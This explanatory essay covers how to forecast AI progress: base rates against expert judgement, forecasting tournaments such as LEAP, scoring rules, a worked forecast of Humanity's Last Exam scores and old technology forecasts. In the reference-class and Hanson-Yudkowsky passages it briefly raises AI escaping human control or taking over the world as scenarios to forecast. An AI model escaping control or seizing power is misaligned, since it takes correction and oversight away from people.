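# Base rates and expert judgement in forecasting AI

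## Base rates, experts and how forecasts are scored

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) use two kinds of evidence. One is the historical record of how often similar things have happened or how fast some quantity has grown. The other is detailed knowledge of AI systems and the firms that build them. The two often lead to different estimates. Since the early 2010s, researchers have run forecasting tournaments, in which people assign probabilities to questions that are later settled by a stated rule, a step called *resolution*. These tournaments provide some evidence on who tends to be more accurate.

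Driverless taxis are a good example of the disagreement. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI forecasts by experts, the public and people with unusually good forecasting records. One early question asked what percentage of US ride-hailing trips autonomous vehicles would provide in 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) puts the existing share at 0.27%, based on Waymo providing about 36,000 of the country's roughly 13.6 million daily trips. A forecaster who knew only that figure and that the share had been doubling every year would predict 2.2% after three doublings. The median expert on the panel answered 7.3%, according to Reynolds in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, an interview the institute published.

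The experts' forecast for 2027 is what tripling every year would give. The two forecasts nearly agree for 2030, since six doublings give 17.3% and the median expert said 20%. The 2027 question resolves on data up to 1 January 2028, so nobody knows yet which forecast is closer.

### Outside view and inside view

The doubling forecast takes the *outside view*, meaning it relies on comparable cases or past data and includes no causal account of the case at hand. An *inside view* forecast starts from the causes at work in the case, such as how many cars Waymo can put on the road and which cities will allow them. The outside view still requires some judgement, for example about when to start the doubling. The question dates its baseline to the end of 2024, but Waymo's figure of 36,000 trips is from April 2025, and doubling from that date gives only about 1.2% by the middle of 2027.

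The distinction comes from *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who called knowledge about the particular case "singular" information and knowledge about how similar cases turned out "distributional" information. For a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales of other novels are distributional. Those other novels are the *reference class*, the set of past cases, and the share of them that sold more than, say, 15,000 copies is a *base rate*. By that definition, the 0.27% for robotaxis is a starting level rather than a base rate. A base rate would be something like the share of new transport services that grew eightfold in three years.

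Kahneman and Tversky thought that people neglect base rates even when they have them. In 1973 they had argued that people predict by resemblance, for example by ranking a student's possible fields of study by how well each one fits a sketch of the student's personality. People make a related error when they plan, because they underestimate how small risks add up. A building goes up on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. With ten independent hazards of 5% each, the chance that at least one occurs is about 40%. Kahneman and Tversky suggested asking how long such projects usually take instead of listing hazards.

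In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes running into this problem himself. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year of meetings, he asked each member to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's specialist in curriculum development, how other teams that had started from scratch had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that, as far as he could recall, the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated their own team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished the book eight years later, but nobody ever used it.

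Fox was the only *domain expert* in the room, a person with professional knowledge of the subject being forecast. He knew the base rate but had still guessed about two years, like everybody else, because he had not connected the other teams with his own until Kahneman asked. An expert can therefore be the best available source for an outside view.

Kahneman calls the accuracy of that forecast a fluke and does not treat the eight years as proof. He relies on the general argument that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and that the forecaster then adjusts up or down for the details of the case.

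It is less clear how far this applies to AI. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that the inside view causes over-optimism because it anchors predictions on plans and scenarios. An academic forecasting the whole field usually has no such plan, unlike a company forecasting its own product. Kahneman and Tversky also conceded in 1977 that some questions have hardly any usable past cases. Their examples were the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 and the date of a cure for leukaemia, where they thought the expert had only singular information. Many AI questions also seem to have few usable past cases.

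The terms "inside view" and "outside view" have also changed in meaning. Kahneman counted his team's extrapolation from its first two chapters as part of the inside view, but people who write about AI often put *trend extrapolation*, the assumption that a quantity will keep changing at its past rate, under the outside view. The EA Forum wiki entry *Inside vs. outside view* notes that writers use the terms in several senses and cites a 2021 proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo to replace them. For AI, the useful distinction is whether a forecast includes a causal account, which places extrapolation under the outside view.

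### Superforecasters and experts

The forecasters with the unusually good record on LEAP are *superforecasters*, generalists who did best in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The name dates from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Six teams gave probabilities for hundreds of geopolitical questions months to a year ahead, as AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project under Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers online and each year put the most accurate 2% into elite teams.

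Mellers and colleagues reported in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) that superforecasters' scores held up two years in a row. If they had earned the title by luck, their scores should have slipped back toward the average the following year. Individual talent may not be the whole explanation, since Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, also credit the Good Judgment Project's win to training, teamwork and the statistical pooling of answers. Forecasters can also earn the title through Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site whose operator certifies a few of its best performers. LEAP has 60 superforecasters alongside its 339 experts.

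Superforecasters and experts both use base rates and inside knowledge, so comparing the two groups is not the same as comparing the two kinds of evidence. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster whom Reynolds interviewed (and a co-author of the LEAP paper), gave 2.2% for robotaxis, the same as the doubling forecast. But he reached that number after reading about Waymo's history, looking at how other technologies had spread, and considering city-by-city regulation and the chance that Elon Musk could suddenly turn existing cars into robotaxis.

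Another LEAP question asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Mayland put the probability by 2030 at 40%, about twice the superforecaster median of 20.5%. The biggest influence on him was a remark rather than a base rate. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said that the company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems.

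Experts also extrapolate. LEAP showed every participant the 0.27% baseline, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews a family of models that project AI's future from trends in computing power and investment. The groups differ in diligence as well. On LEAP, 47% of the superforecasters' written explanations were longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'. So when one group forecasts better than the other, we can't tell from the result alone whether the cause is method, practice, effort or knowledge. The two groups mostly agree on LEAP, but where they differ, the experts tend to expect more progress.

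### Two scores and one worked example

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Some authors add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every figure, so scores from two publications can be compared directly only if both use the same scale.

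The *logarithmic score* uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Logarithmic score = −ln(*p*) if the event happens, −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't

Lower is again better, and a constant 50% earns 0.69. (Some authors drop the minus sign, and then higher is better.)

In a hypothetical example, two people forecast whether robotaxis will provide more than 5% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027. One uses the base rate and puts the probability at 10%, while the other, a specialist, puts it at 40%.

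| Forecast | Brier, if yes | Brier, if no | Logarithmic, if yes | Logarithmic, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.51 |

Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance is *q*, the expected Brier score of a forecast *p* is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The expected logarithmic score is also best when *p* equals *q*. In this example, the 10% forecast has the better expected Brier score as long as the true chance is below 25%.

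The two rules differ most over confident mistakes. Suppose an event happens after one person gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who said 0% would get an infinitely bad logarithmic score. The choice of rule therefore matters a good deal for rare and very harmful events. Neither rule fits a forecast such as 7.3% of trips, because that is a quantity rather than a probability. The simplest measure for such forecasts is the distance between forecast and outcome.

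### Calibration and the trouble with single outcomes

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 20% likely, about a fifth of them happen. Calibration is desirable, but a well-calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. If 30 of 100 questions turn out "yes", a person who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21. Suppose a second person says 10% on 60 of the questions, of which 6 come true, and 60% on the other 40, of which 24 come true. They are equally well calibrated but score better, at 0.15, because they can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

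Calibration, like accuracy generally, can only be judged over many questions. If robotaxis stay under 5% in the earlier example, the forecaster who said 10% will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the one who said 40% will have given it 60%, so the result favours the first by odds of 1.5 to 1. After a two-year wait, somebody who started with no opinion about which forecaster was better informed should be only 60% confident in the first.

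The number of questions needed to tell two forecasters apart depends on how much their forecasts differ. Suppose the true chance is 10% on every question and one forecaster always says so. If a rival always says 40%, roughly 16 independent questions are enough for the gap in average Brier scores to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. If the rival says 15%, it takes nearly 600. AI questions are also seldom independent, since one unexpectedly fast year can shift the outcomes of dozens of them in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no stock of resolved forecasts for checking anyone's calibration on the biggest question, which is when AI will do most economically valuable work at human level or better.

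### What makes a comparison fair

Tetlock and colleagues describe forecasting tournaments as "level-playing-field competitions", a standard that most informal comparisons between forecasters don't meet. A level playing field requires, among other things, that everyone answer the same questions. Average scores depend heavily on how hard the questions are, so a mediocre forecaster who answers only near-certain ones will outscore a good one who answers toss-ups.

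Two forecasts address the same question only if they share a resolution rule. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, developed with the AI model Claude, and MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* now lists the problem as mathematically solved. The LEAP question, however, resolves on credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes. Under its rules, the institute considers a solution only after at least two years in print. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the announcement historic and defends the "unhurried nature" of the evaluation.

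Mayland found the two-year rule and put 2% on a solution by the end of 2027. On his reading of the question, he will probably score very well for that date, even though AI has already proved the theorem. A looser reading of "credible reports" could lower his score. Forecasters who gave a high probability because they expected AI to find a proof were right about the proof but may still lose points.

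The forecasts also need to be made on the same date. LEAP began in June 2025, so a person answering its questions in December 2026 has eighteen more months of news than the first forecasters had.

Making sure forecasters have the same information is harder. LEAP asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist, and showed participants a baseline of 2%. A later version of the underlying study implied about 4.1%. Panellists can still be compared with each other, since they all saw the same wrong number, but comparing them with an outsider who saw the corrected one would be unfair. Mayland suspected that information was also unequal on the Millennium question, where many panellists may never have come across the remark by Hassabis.

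A comparison between forecasters with unequal information is sometimes more telling when the less informed side wins. AI Impacts quotes a claim that the Good Judgment Project beat an internal prediction market of intelligence analysts by 25 or 30 percent, even though the analysts had classified information. That result is evidence of the volunteers' good judgement. If the analysts had won, it would have been unclear whether the reason was their judgement or the classified information. Employees of AI companies have a comparable advantage when they forecast AI. This is a reason to listen to them if the aim is only to find the most accurate source, but finding out which way of reasoning works requires a comparison without that advantage.

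### Four steps for an AI question

1. Write down the base-rate forecast first, before reading what any expert thinks. The choice of reference class can change the number a lot, so it is worth trying more than one.
2. Ask whether specialists are likely to have an edge on this question. They may know something that the past data leave out, or have had regular feedback on similar forecasts.
3. Look up who has been more accurate on this kind of question. Besides LEAP, a main source is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts.
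4. Combine the two, moving away from the base rate only as far as the specialists' edge and their record justify. For robotaxis in 2027, that means deciding how far to go from 2.2% toward 7.3%.

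## Writing a base-rate forecast for an AI question

To make a base-rate forecast, the forecaster sets the rule that will settle the question, lists reference classes (sets of past cases) that could bear on it, computes a forecast from each one, and turns the spread of results into a probability distribution. The hard part is choosing the reference classes, and people have argued about that choice for AI since at least 2005.

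### Fixing the question

Humanity's Last Exam is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems, made up of 2,500 expert-level academic questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) built it because leading models already scored above 90% on popular older tests, as they explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Suppose that somebody in late January 2026 wants to forecast the top score on it a year later.

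"The top score" is still too vague to settle the question. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page describes a preview version, a final version from April 2025 and a "rolling" version, in which harder questions have replaced some easy ones. A model could easily score differently on each. The choice of leaderboard matters too. On Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, the leading entry is for Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a fallback, and a strict rule might not count a score that two models share.

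Even with a clear rule, the first reported number can be wrong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* originally gave 66.3% as the year-end result on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and later corrected it to 72.6%. The rule for the example will be the highest score by any system on the final 2,500-question version.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the *no-change forecast*. If *y*₁ is the value now, then at any later date:

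No change = *y*₁

Using a recent figure as the forecast works better than it sounds. In his lecture notes *Forecasting zeroth and first order*, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt asks how many people the US deported in 2018. The answer is 337,287, close to the 2016 figure of 332,227. The same method would do worse on border apprehensions, which can change quickly from year to year.

*Trend extrapolation* also needs an earlier value. If *y*₀ is the value one year ago and *h* is the number of years ahead, the two simplest versions are:

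Linear = *y*₁ + *h*(*y*₁ − *y*₀)

Exponential = *y*₁ × (*y*₁ / *y*₀)ʰ

A linear forecast adds the same amount each year, and an exponential forecast multiplies by the same factor. Exponential growth eventually reaches a limit. Steinhardt points out that Tesla's revenue grew about 50% a year from 2015 to 2020, and that at this rate Tesla would make up more than half of the US economy by 2035. A quantity with no obvious ceiling, such as the length of task that an AI system can finish, may grow exponentially for longer than a test score, which has a maximum.

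Scores that can't exceed 100% call for a *logistic* curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens near a ceiling *C*:

Logistic = *C* / (1 + exp(−(*at* + *b*)))

Here *t* is time, and the forecaster picks *a* and *b* to fit the past scores. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) fits this type of curve only to record-setting models. Equivalently, the ratio *y* / (*C* − *y*) grows by the same factor every year, so two past scores are enough to draw the curve. This form is easier to use by hand.

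The third baseline is the frequency of the outcome in a reference class. If the outcome occurred in *k* of *n* past cases:

Frequency = *k* / *n*

In *Base rates and reference classes* (2021), Steinhardt used it to estimate, in November 2021, the chance that Joe Biden would still be president three years later. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 had run their full length, or 84%. Biden had already served 288 days, and leaving out the five presidents who hadn't lasted that long raises the figure to 92%. Death rates for a man of Biden's age gave 85%. The three classes nearly agree, so it hardly matters which one the forecaster prefers. (When *k* is zero, a correction known as Laplace's rule keeps the forecast above zero.)

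### The baselines on one benchmark

Soon after the exam came out in early 2025, the best score was 8.5%, by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. About a year later Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 38.3%, according to the online article *Humanity’s Last Exam* (2026). Treating the gap as exactly one year gives these forecasts for January 2027:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| No change | 38.3% |
| Linear trend | 68.1% |
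| Logistic trend, ceiling 100% | 80.6% |
| Logistic trend, ceiling 90% | 75.6% |
| Exponential trend | 172.6% |

The exponential forecast is impossible, so the forecaster can drop it. The others still span more than 40 points, although they all use the same two scores.

The lower ceiling allows for faulty questions, since a model can't get full marks on a test with errors in its answer key. Nobody knows the right ceiling for this exam. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) estimated ceilings of 94% and 92% for two older benchmarks, but also an impossible 104% for a third, so the estimates are rough.

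Past scores don't settle the choice between a line and a logistic curve either. Krakauer fitted several growth curves to the record scores on five benchmarks. A line fitted best on two mathematics tests, a logistic curve on tests of general and scientific knowledge, and an asymmetric version of the logistic curve on a coding test. But each benchmark had only seven to ten record scores, and for three of the five, the best and worst curves fitted almost equally well. The exam's own history is similar. GPT-5 scored 25.3% in August 2025, when the line would have been at 24% and the logistic curve at 20%. It makes sense to compute and keep both forecasts.

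Past scores on a benchmark are also poor predictors of future scores when nearly every model scores close to zero or close to the maximum, because there is no visible trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) avoids this problem by placing models on a common capability scale across many benchmarks. Under its "naive" extrapolation, the best models gain 1.8 units in three years, twice the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The drawback is that the forecaster must then convert those units back into a score on the benchmark being forecast.

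### Other benchmarks as a reference class

Scores on other benchmarks offer a check that doesn't depend on the exam's short history. At least one cause affects both sets of scores, because developers tune their models to do well on prominent leaderboards (University of Sydney, 2026). Epoch AI lists scores from the beginning and end of 2025 for four benchmarks with a 0 to 100% scale.

A fairer measure than raw gains is the share of the remaining distance to 100% that models covered during the year, because a benchmark at 72% has less room to rise than one at 24%. The last column applies that share to the exam's 38.3%.

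| Benchmark | Start of 2025 | End of 2025 | Share of distance covered | Implied exam score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40.7% | 22% | 52% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software fixes) | 71.7% | 80.9% | 33% | 58% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 72.6% | 64% | 78% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 82% | 72% | 83% |

If the question were whether the top score will pass 60%, the frequency baseline would be two out of four, or 50%. Four cases are very few, and they all come from 2025, so they share whatever made progress fast or slow that year.

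The benchmark's age gives a more aggressive forecast. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Krakauer sets the saturation threshold at 90%, and the exam turns two in January 2027, so this reference class suggests a score of about 90% by then. One reason to discount this forecast is that "leading" benchmarks are a selected group. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues collected 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing for *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022). Scores on a large fraction of them quickly approached saturation, but many benchmarks never came into wide use, and progress often came in unforeseen bursts.

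*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) provides evidence against treating the exam as a special case just because its makers designed it to be hard. The paper looked for features that go with saturation and found that a benchmark's age and the size of its test set had the most consistent effects. Common design safeguards, such as keeping the test data private, made no reliable difference. These findings are of little help in estimating how fast this particular exam should saturate.

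### From a spread to a distribution

The forecaster now has answers from 38% to 90% and has to decide how much each deserves. Steinhardt's *Combining forecasts* recommends weighting a reference class by its similarity to the case and by its number of past cases. For a class with frequency *p* among *n* cases:

Weight = 1 / (*s*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/(*n* − 1))

The forecaster uses judgement to set *s*, the likely gap between the reference class's true frequency and the probability for the case at hand. The other term is the noise from having few cases in the class.

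Steinhardt combined several reference classes to forecast whether the book *Will* would stay among Amazon's three best-selling nonfiction titles. One class had 15 past cases, and another, more similar to *Will*, had only two. Steinhardt gave the larger class about ten times the weight, and the combined forecast was 34%. Looking for a better class helped more than refining the weights. A colleague noticed that autobiographies tend to stay near the top for a while and put the chance well above 50%, and the book did stay in the top three.

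For the exam, one reasonable set of weights is 10% on no change, 25% on the linear trend, 25% on the logistic trend with a 100% ceiling, and 10% on each of the four benchmark comparisons. The two-year rule gets no weight because it is loose and relies on the most successful benchmarks. Each forecast has its own error, so each becomes the centre of a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The record can't fall below 38.3% or rise above 100%, so any probability outside those limits moves to the nearest limit.

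The combined distribution has a median score of about 70%, with an 80% chance of a score between 44% and 89% and about a 70% chance of a score above 60%. Someone who chose different weights would get different numbers, but could at least say which weight caused the difference.

Claude Fable 5 had the top score on Artificial Analysis, 55.5%. Any comparison with it is provisional, because the forecast question uses a different leaderboard and the year isn't over. If the final answer were 55.5%, the no-change forecast would be 17 points too low, the linear trend 13 too high and the logistic trend 25 too high. The combined median would be about 14 points too high, but the result would fall well inside the 80% range.

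### Why AI has so many reference classes

Every case belongs to many classes, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the *reference-class problem*. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by a superforecaster, considers how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un will live. Male life expectancy in the country is 68. Kim's brother died at 46, his father lived to 70 and his grandfather to 82. The right class may instead be dictators, or dictators of small nuclear powers who remember what happened to Muammar Gaddafi after he gave up his nuclear programme, though Kim is the only member of that last class. Narrowing a class makes the cases more alike but leaves fewer of them, and no formula determines where to stop.

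With AI, the classes differ in kind as well as in width:

| If AI belongs with... | ...then the past suggests |
|---|---|
| Software | Regular improvements that firms adopt and patch as usual |
| General-purpose technologies, such as electricity | Large economic effects that take decades to spread |
| Failed predictions of machine intelligence | Forecasts of a dramatic change will be wrong again |
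| New intelligent species | The newcomer may come to dominate the others |

The choice of reference class matters much less for narrow questions than for broad ones. A forecaster who thinks of AI as software and one who thinks of it as a new species can use the same four benchmarks to predict an exam score. They will disagree far more about whether AI will transform the economy or escape human control, and on those questions the new-species class has at best one past case, the human species.

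### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, argued about outside-view forecasts of AI on a mailing list in October 2005. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, held that no past situation was similar enough to AI to allow an outside view of when it would arrive. Kahneman's textbook team had an obvious reference class in other curriculum projects, but Yudkowsky thought that people who have to invent a class tend to know already what answer they want.

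Hanson proposed collecting past predictions of events that were supposedly unlike anything before, and counting how many came true. Yudkowsky asked why that reference class was better than predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. In his reply, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) accepted that a forecaster can bias the result by leaving out inconvenient cases. But he thought inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view usually improves on them, and he pointed to simple linear models that beat expert intuition. He also quoted Kahneman and Lovallo's warning that people treat big decisions as unique even when comparable cases exist.

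Hanson made a base-rate forecast in *Outside View of Singularity* in 2008. His reference class was the rare occasions when growth sped up: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. According to figures Yudkowsky later quoted from him, brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters every 230,000 years, the farming population every 860 years, and the modern economy about every 15. Each new mode grew roughly 60 to 270 times faster than the one before. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, and Hanson's own estimate was a week to a month. He also predicted only moderate inequality between the leaders and everyone else, because the gains to first movers had shrunk with each transition, which implies that a single AI in a basement would not take over the world.

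Yudkowsky's fullest answer is *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, where he grants that the outside view works for homework. A student who has several times planned to finish an assignment ten days early, and finished it one day early, will probably do so again, because the next assignment is as similar to the earlier ones as they are to each other. Yudkowsky saw no such similarity among the items on Hanson's list, where farming differs enormously from brains and both differ from AI.

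Yudkowsky also objected that anybody can pick a reference class that suits their view, which he called "reference class tennis". A commenter called taw had put belief in a technological singularity in the class of beliefs in a coming new world, with a supposed success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky said that, if he had to choose, he would class self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and conclude that business-as-usual forecasts would look far too cautious. Whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards that their class was the right one. He preferred to reason about causes and accept vague predictions.

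Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion and had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length. He saw inside and outside views as a continuum. He judged an argument by whether its concepts had proved useful elsewhere, and he doubted that "self-improving" had. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson didn't usually shut down debate, but maintained that the 2008 post did, because it dismissed objections in advance as showing off inside knowledge.

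Yudkowsky is more convincing than Hanson about Hanson's growth forecast. Three speed-ups are too few to support a range as narrow as a week to a month, especially when someone else can pick different transitions. But Yudkowsky's barrel test also suggests that outside views should work for AI benchmarks. Benchmarks come close to passing the test because there are many of them, developers push on them in similar ways, and they resemble the next benchmark about as much as they resemble each other. Hanson's challenge to the alternative is also fair, because a causal story about AI that has never produced a tested prediction isn't obviously safer than a weak analogy.

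When people disagree about which reference class to use, Luke Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) suggests using several, weighting them by relevance, and then adjusting for what is known about the case. He suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that others exist. Using several classes helps reduce overconfidence in a single one, though people can still disagree about the weights.

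In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, recommended dropping the term "outside view". He had heard people apply it to reference classes, trend extrapolation, expert surveys, corrections for bias, and the feeling that a claim sounds too much like science fiction. His lists of outside views and inside views both included the same well-known model of AI timelines. He roughly estimated that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class.

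Kokotajlo's main worry was that people trust the other methods called "the outside view" more than the evidence justifies. That evidence concerns reference classes with many similar cases, so it doesn't support a hunch that something is too weird to happen. He doesn't object to any of the methods, but he wants people to name the one they are using, and to say "analogy" when the cases are few and the likeness is loose, as when somebody compares AI to a new intelligent species.

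In a critical review below the post, one commenter replied that people misuse many good words, including "truth", and that it is enough to ask what somebody means. Another kept using both terms because reasoning from patterns differs from reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the milder advice very sensible but stood by the stronger version. The disagreement has little practical effect on a written forecast, since "linear trend from two scores" is more informative than "outside view" whatever one thinks of the term.

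### A superforecaster's two forecasts

Reynolds' interview with Dan Mayland shows the method in use. Before estimating anything for robotaxis, Mayland checked what counts as ride-hailing and whether the engineering body that defines "Level 4" autonomy often changed its definitions. He then compared the 0.27% baseline with the question's resolution rule. The baseline covers only Waymo, which publishes good data, but the final count must include Tesla and other companies that may be less open about theirs.

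Mayland next estimated the trend. He judged that robotaxis were near the start of the steep part of their adoption curve and settled on annual doubling. Then he did a *pre-mortem*, imagining that the forecast had failed and asking why. Robotaxis might spread faster if regulators were relaxed and Tesla converted its existing cars all at once, or more slowly if an accident led to a backlash. Mayland noted that a single flat year matters a great deal when growth is exponential. Here it would cut his 2030 forecast from 17.3% to about 8.6%.

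The Millennium Prize question had no comparable trend. Reynolds suggested a base rate of one solution every 25 years, counting from the announcement of the prizes in 2000. Mayland objected that the problems were about a century old on average, much older than the prizes, and that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven. One solution every 25 years implies about an 18% chance of another within five years, while one per 700 problem-years (seven problems, each open for about a century) implies about a 4% chance for the remaining six.

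Mayland's 40% forecast for 2030 was far above both. Hassabis's remark and the general pace of AI had moved him away from the base rate. When Reynolds asked whether mathematics benchmarks were a useful reference class, Mayland said he didn't know. In his pre-mortem for this question, he thought he was more likely to be underestimating AI progress than overestimating it.

### Signs of a bad base rate

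- The forecast uses only one class. This did no harm with Biden, where the alternatives agreed, but a forecaster who tried only one method on Humanity's Last Exam could have ended up anywhere from 38% to 90%.
- The data are stale. AI Digest, which ran the forecasting survey behind Epoch AI's article, originally gave participants starting scores of 55% for SWE-Bench Verified and 2% for FrontierMath. OpenAI's o3 model had then raised them to 71.7% and 24%. With the old figures, the implied exam scores rise from 58% to 74% and from 52% to 63%. All four benchmarks would then point above 60%, and the frequency baseline would jump from 50% to 100%.
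- The baseline measures something other than what the rule will count, as it would if a forecaster extended Waymo's figures to a question that covers every company.
- The forecaster chose the class after the answer. Steinhardt's example is an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the 2016 election. Its class was candidates who are good with the media but "could never be president", and naturally none of them had ever won.

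The last fault is easy to commit with the exam too. Models covered about 33% of the distance to 100% in its first year. Covering 33% of the remaining distance would give 58%, which is closer to the actual score of 55.5% than any trend in the first table. Anyone who adopts that rule now is choosing it because they have seen the score. Steinhardt recommends using the simplest class available, or averaging over many ways of constructing one. Writing down the classes before computing any forecasts also guards against this fault, and takes only a few minutes.

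## Checking for a specialist advantage: past forecasts of technology and politics

After writing down a base-rate forecast, the forecaster has to decide whether specialists are likely to improve on it. Old forecasts can provide evidence because enough time has passed to check them. Specialists have sometimes had an advantage, but fair comparisons are rare, and most reviews of old technology forecasts include no comparison between specialists and anyone else.

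### Old technology forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurologist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight people with scientific backgrounds rate each forecast from 1 (most accurate) to 5 (least accurate). About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. The panel gave good ratings to the forecasts of business use of computers and satellite broadcasts into homes, and poor ratings to the forecast of human hibernation.

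Kahn and Wiener had been far more confident than that. They wrote that for each innovation somebody responsible could argue "a great likelihood" of success by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considers the more charitable reading that they meant only that most items had decent odds. He leans against it because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, on which the two would have bet at odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 (probabilities of 17% to 83%). This implies that they put the items on the main list above 83%. For comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a fairly hard general-knowledge question are right 70 to 80% of the time.

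Kahn's own expertise didn't visibly help. Two of the four worst-rated forecasts, on mining with nuclear explosives and on cheap missile defence, were close to the subject that had made him famous. The subject of the forecast mattered more. Albright reports that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than 50%. He credits the steady trends behind computing, which suggests that someone who only extended past trends might have done well too.

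Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked American predictions and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the technology being forecast.

Military forecasts from the 1990s seem to have been more accurate. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) assessed several authors' forecasts for 2020 in areas from unmanned systems to guns and missiles. They rated overall accuracy as quite high, though it differed greatly between information technologies and technologies that work by physical effects. Without rival forecasts of the same systems, it's hard to tell how much skill this took.

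Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, but that the events experts predicted were the most likely to have happened at some point. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. That would be useful for forecasting AI, but the experts may just have chosen safer events to predict.

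The follow-up, Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, covered forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Mullins's team took 769 forecasts from 16 documents and managed to check 435. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. An event predicted in 1990 for 2000, for example, had to happen between 1997 and 2003. By that rule about 35% succeeded. Leaving out two categories with fewer than ten forecasts each, the results by method were:

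| Method | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

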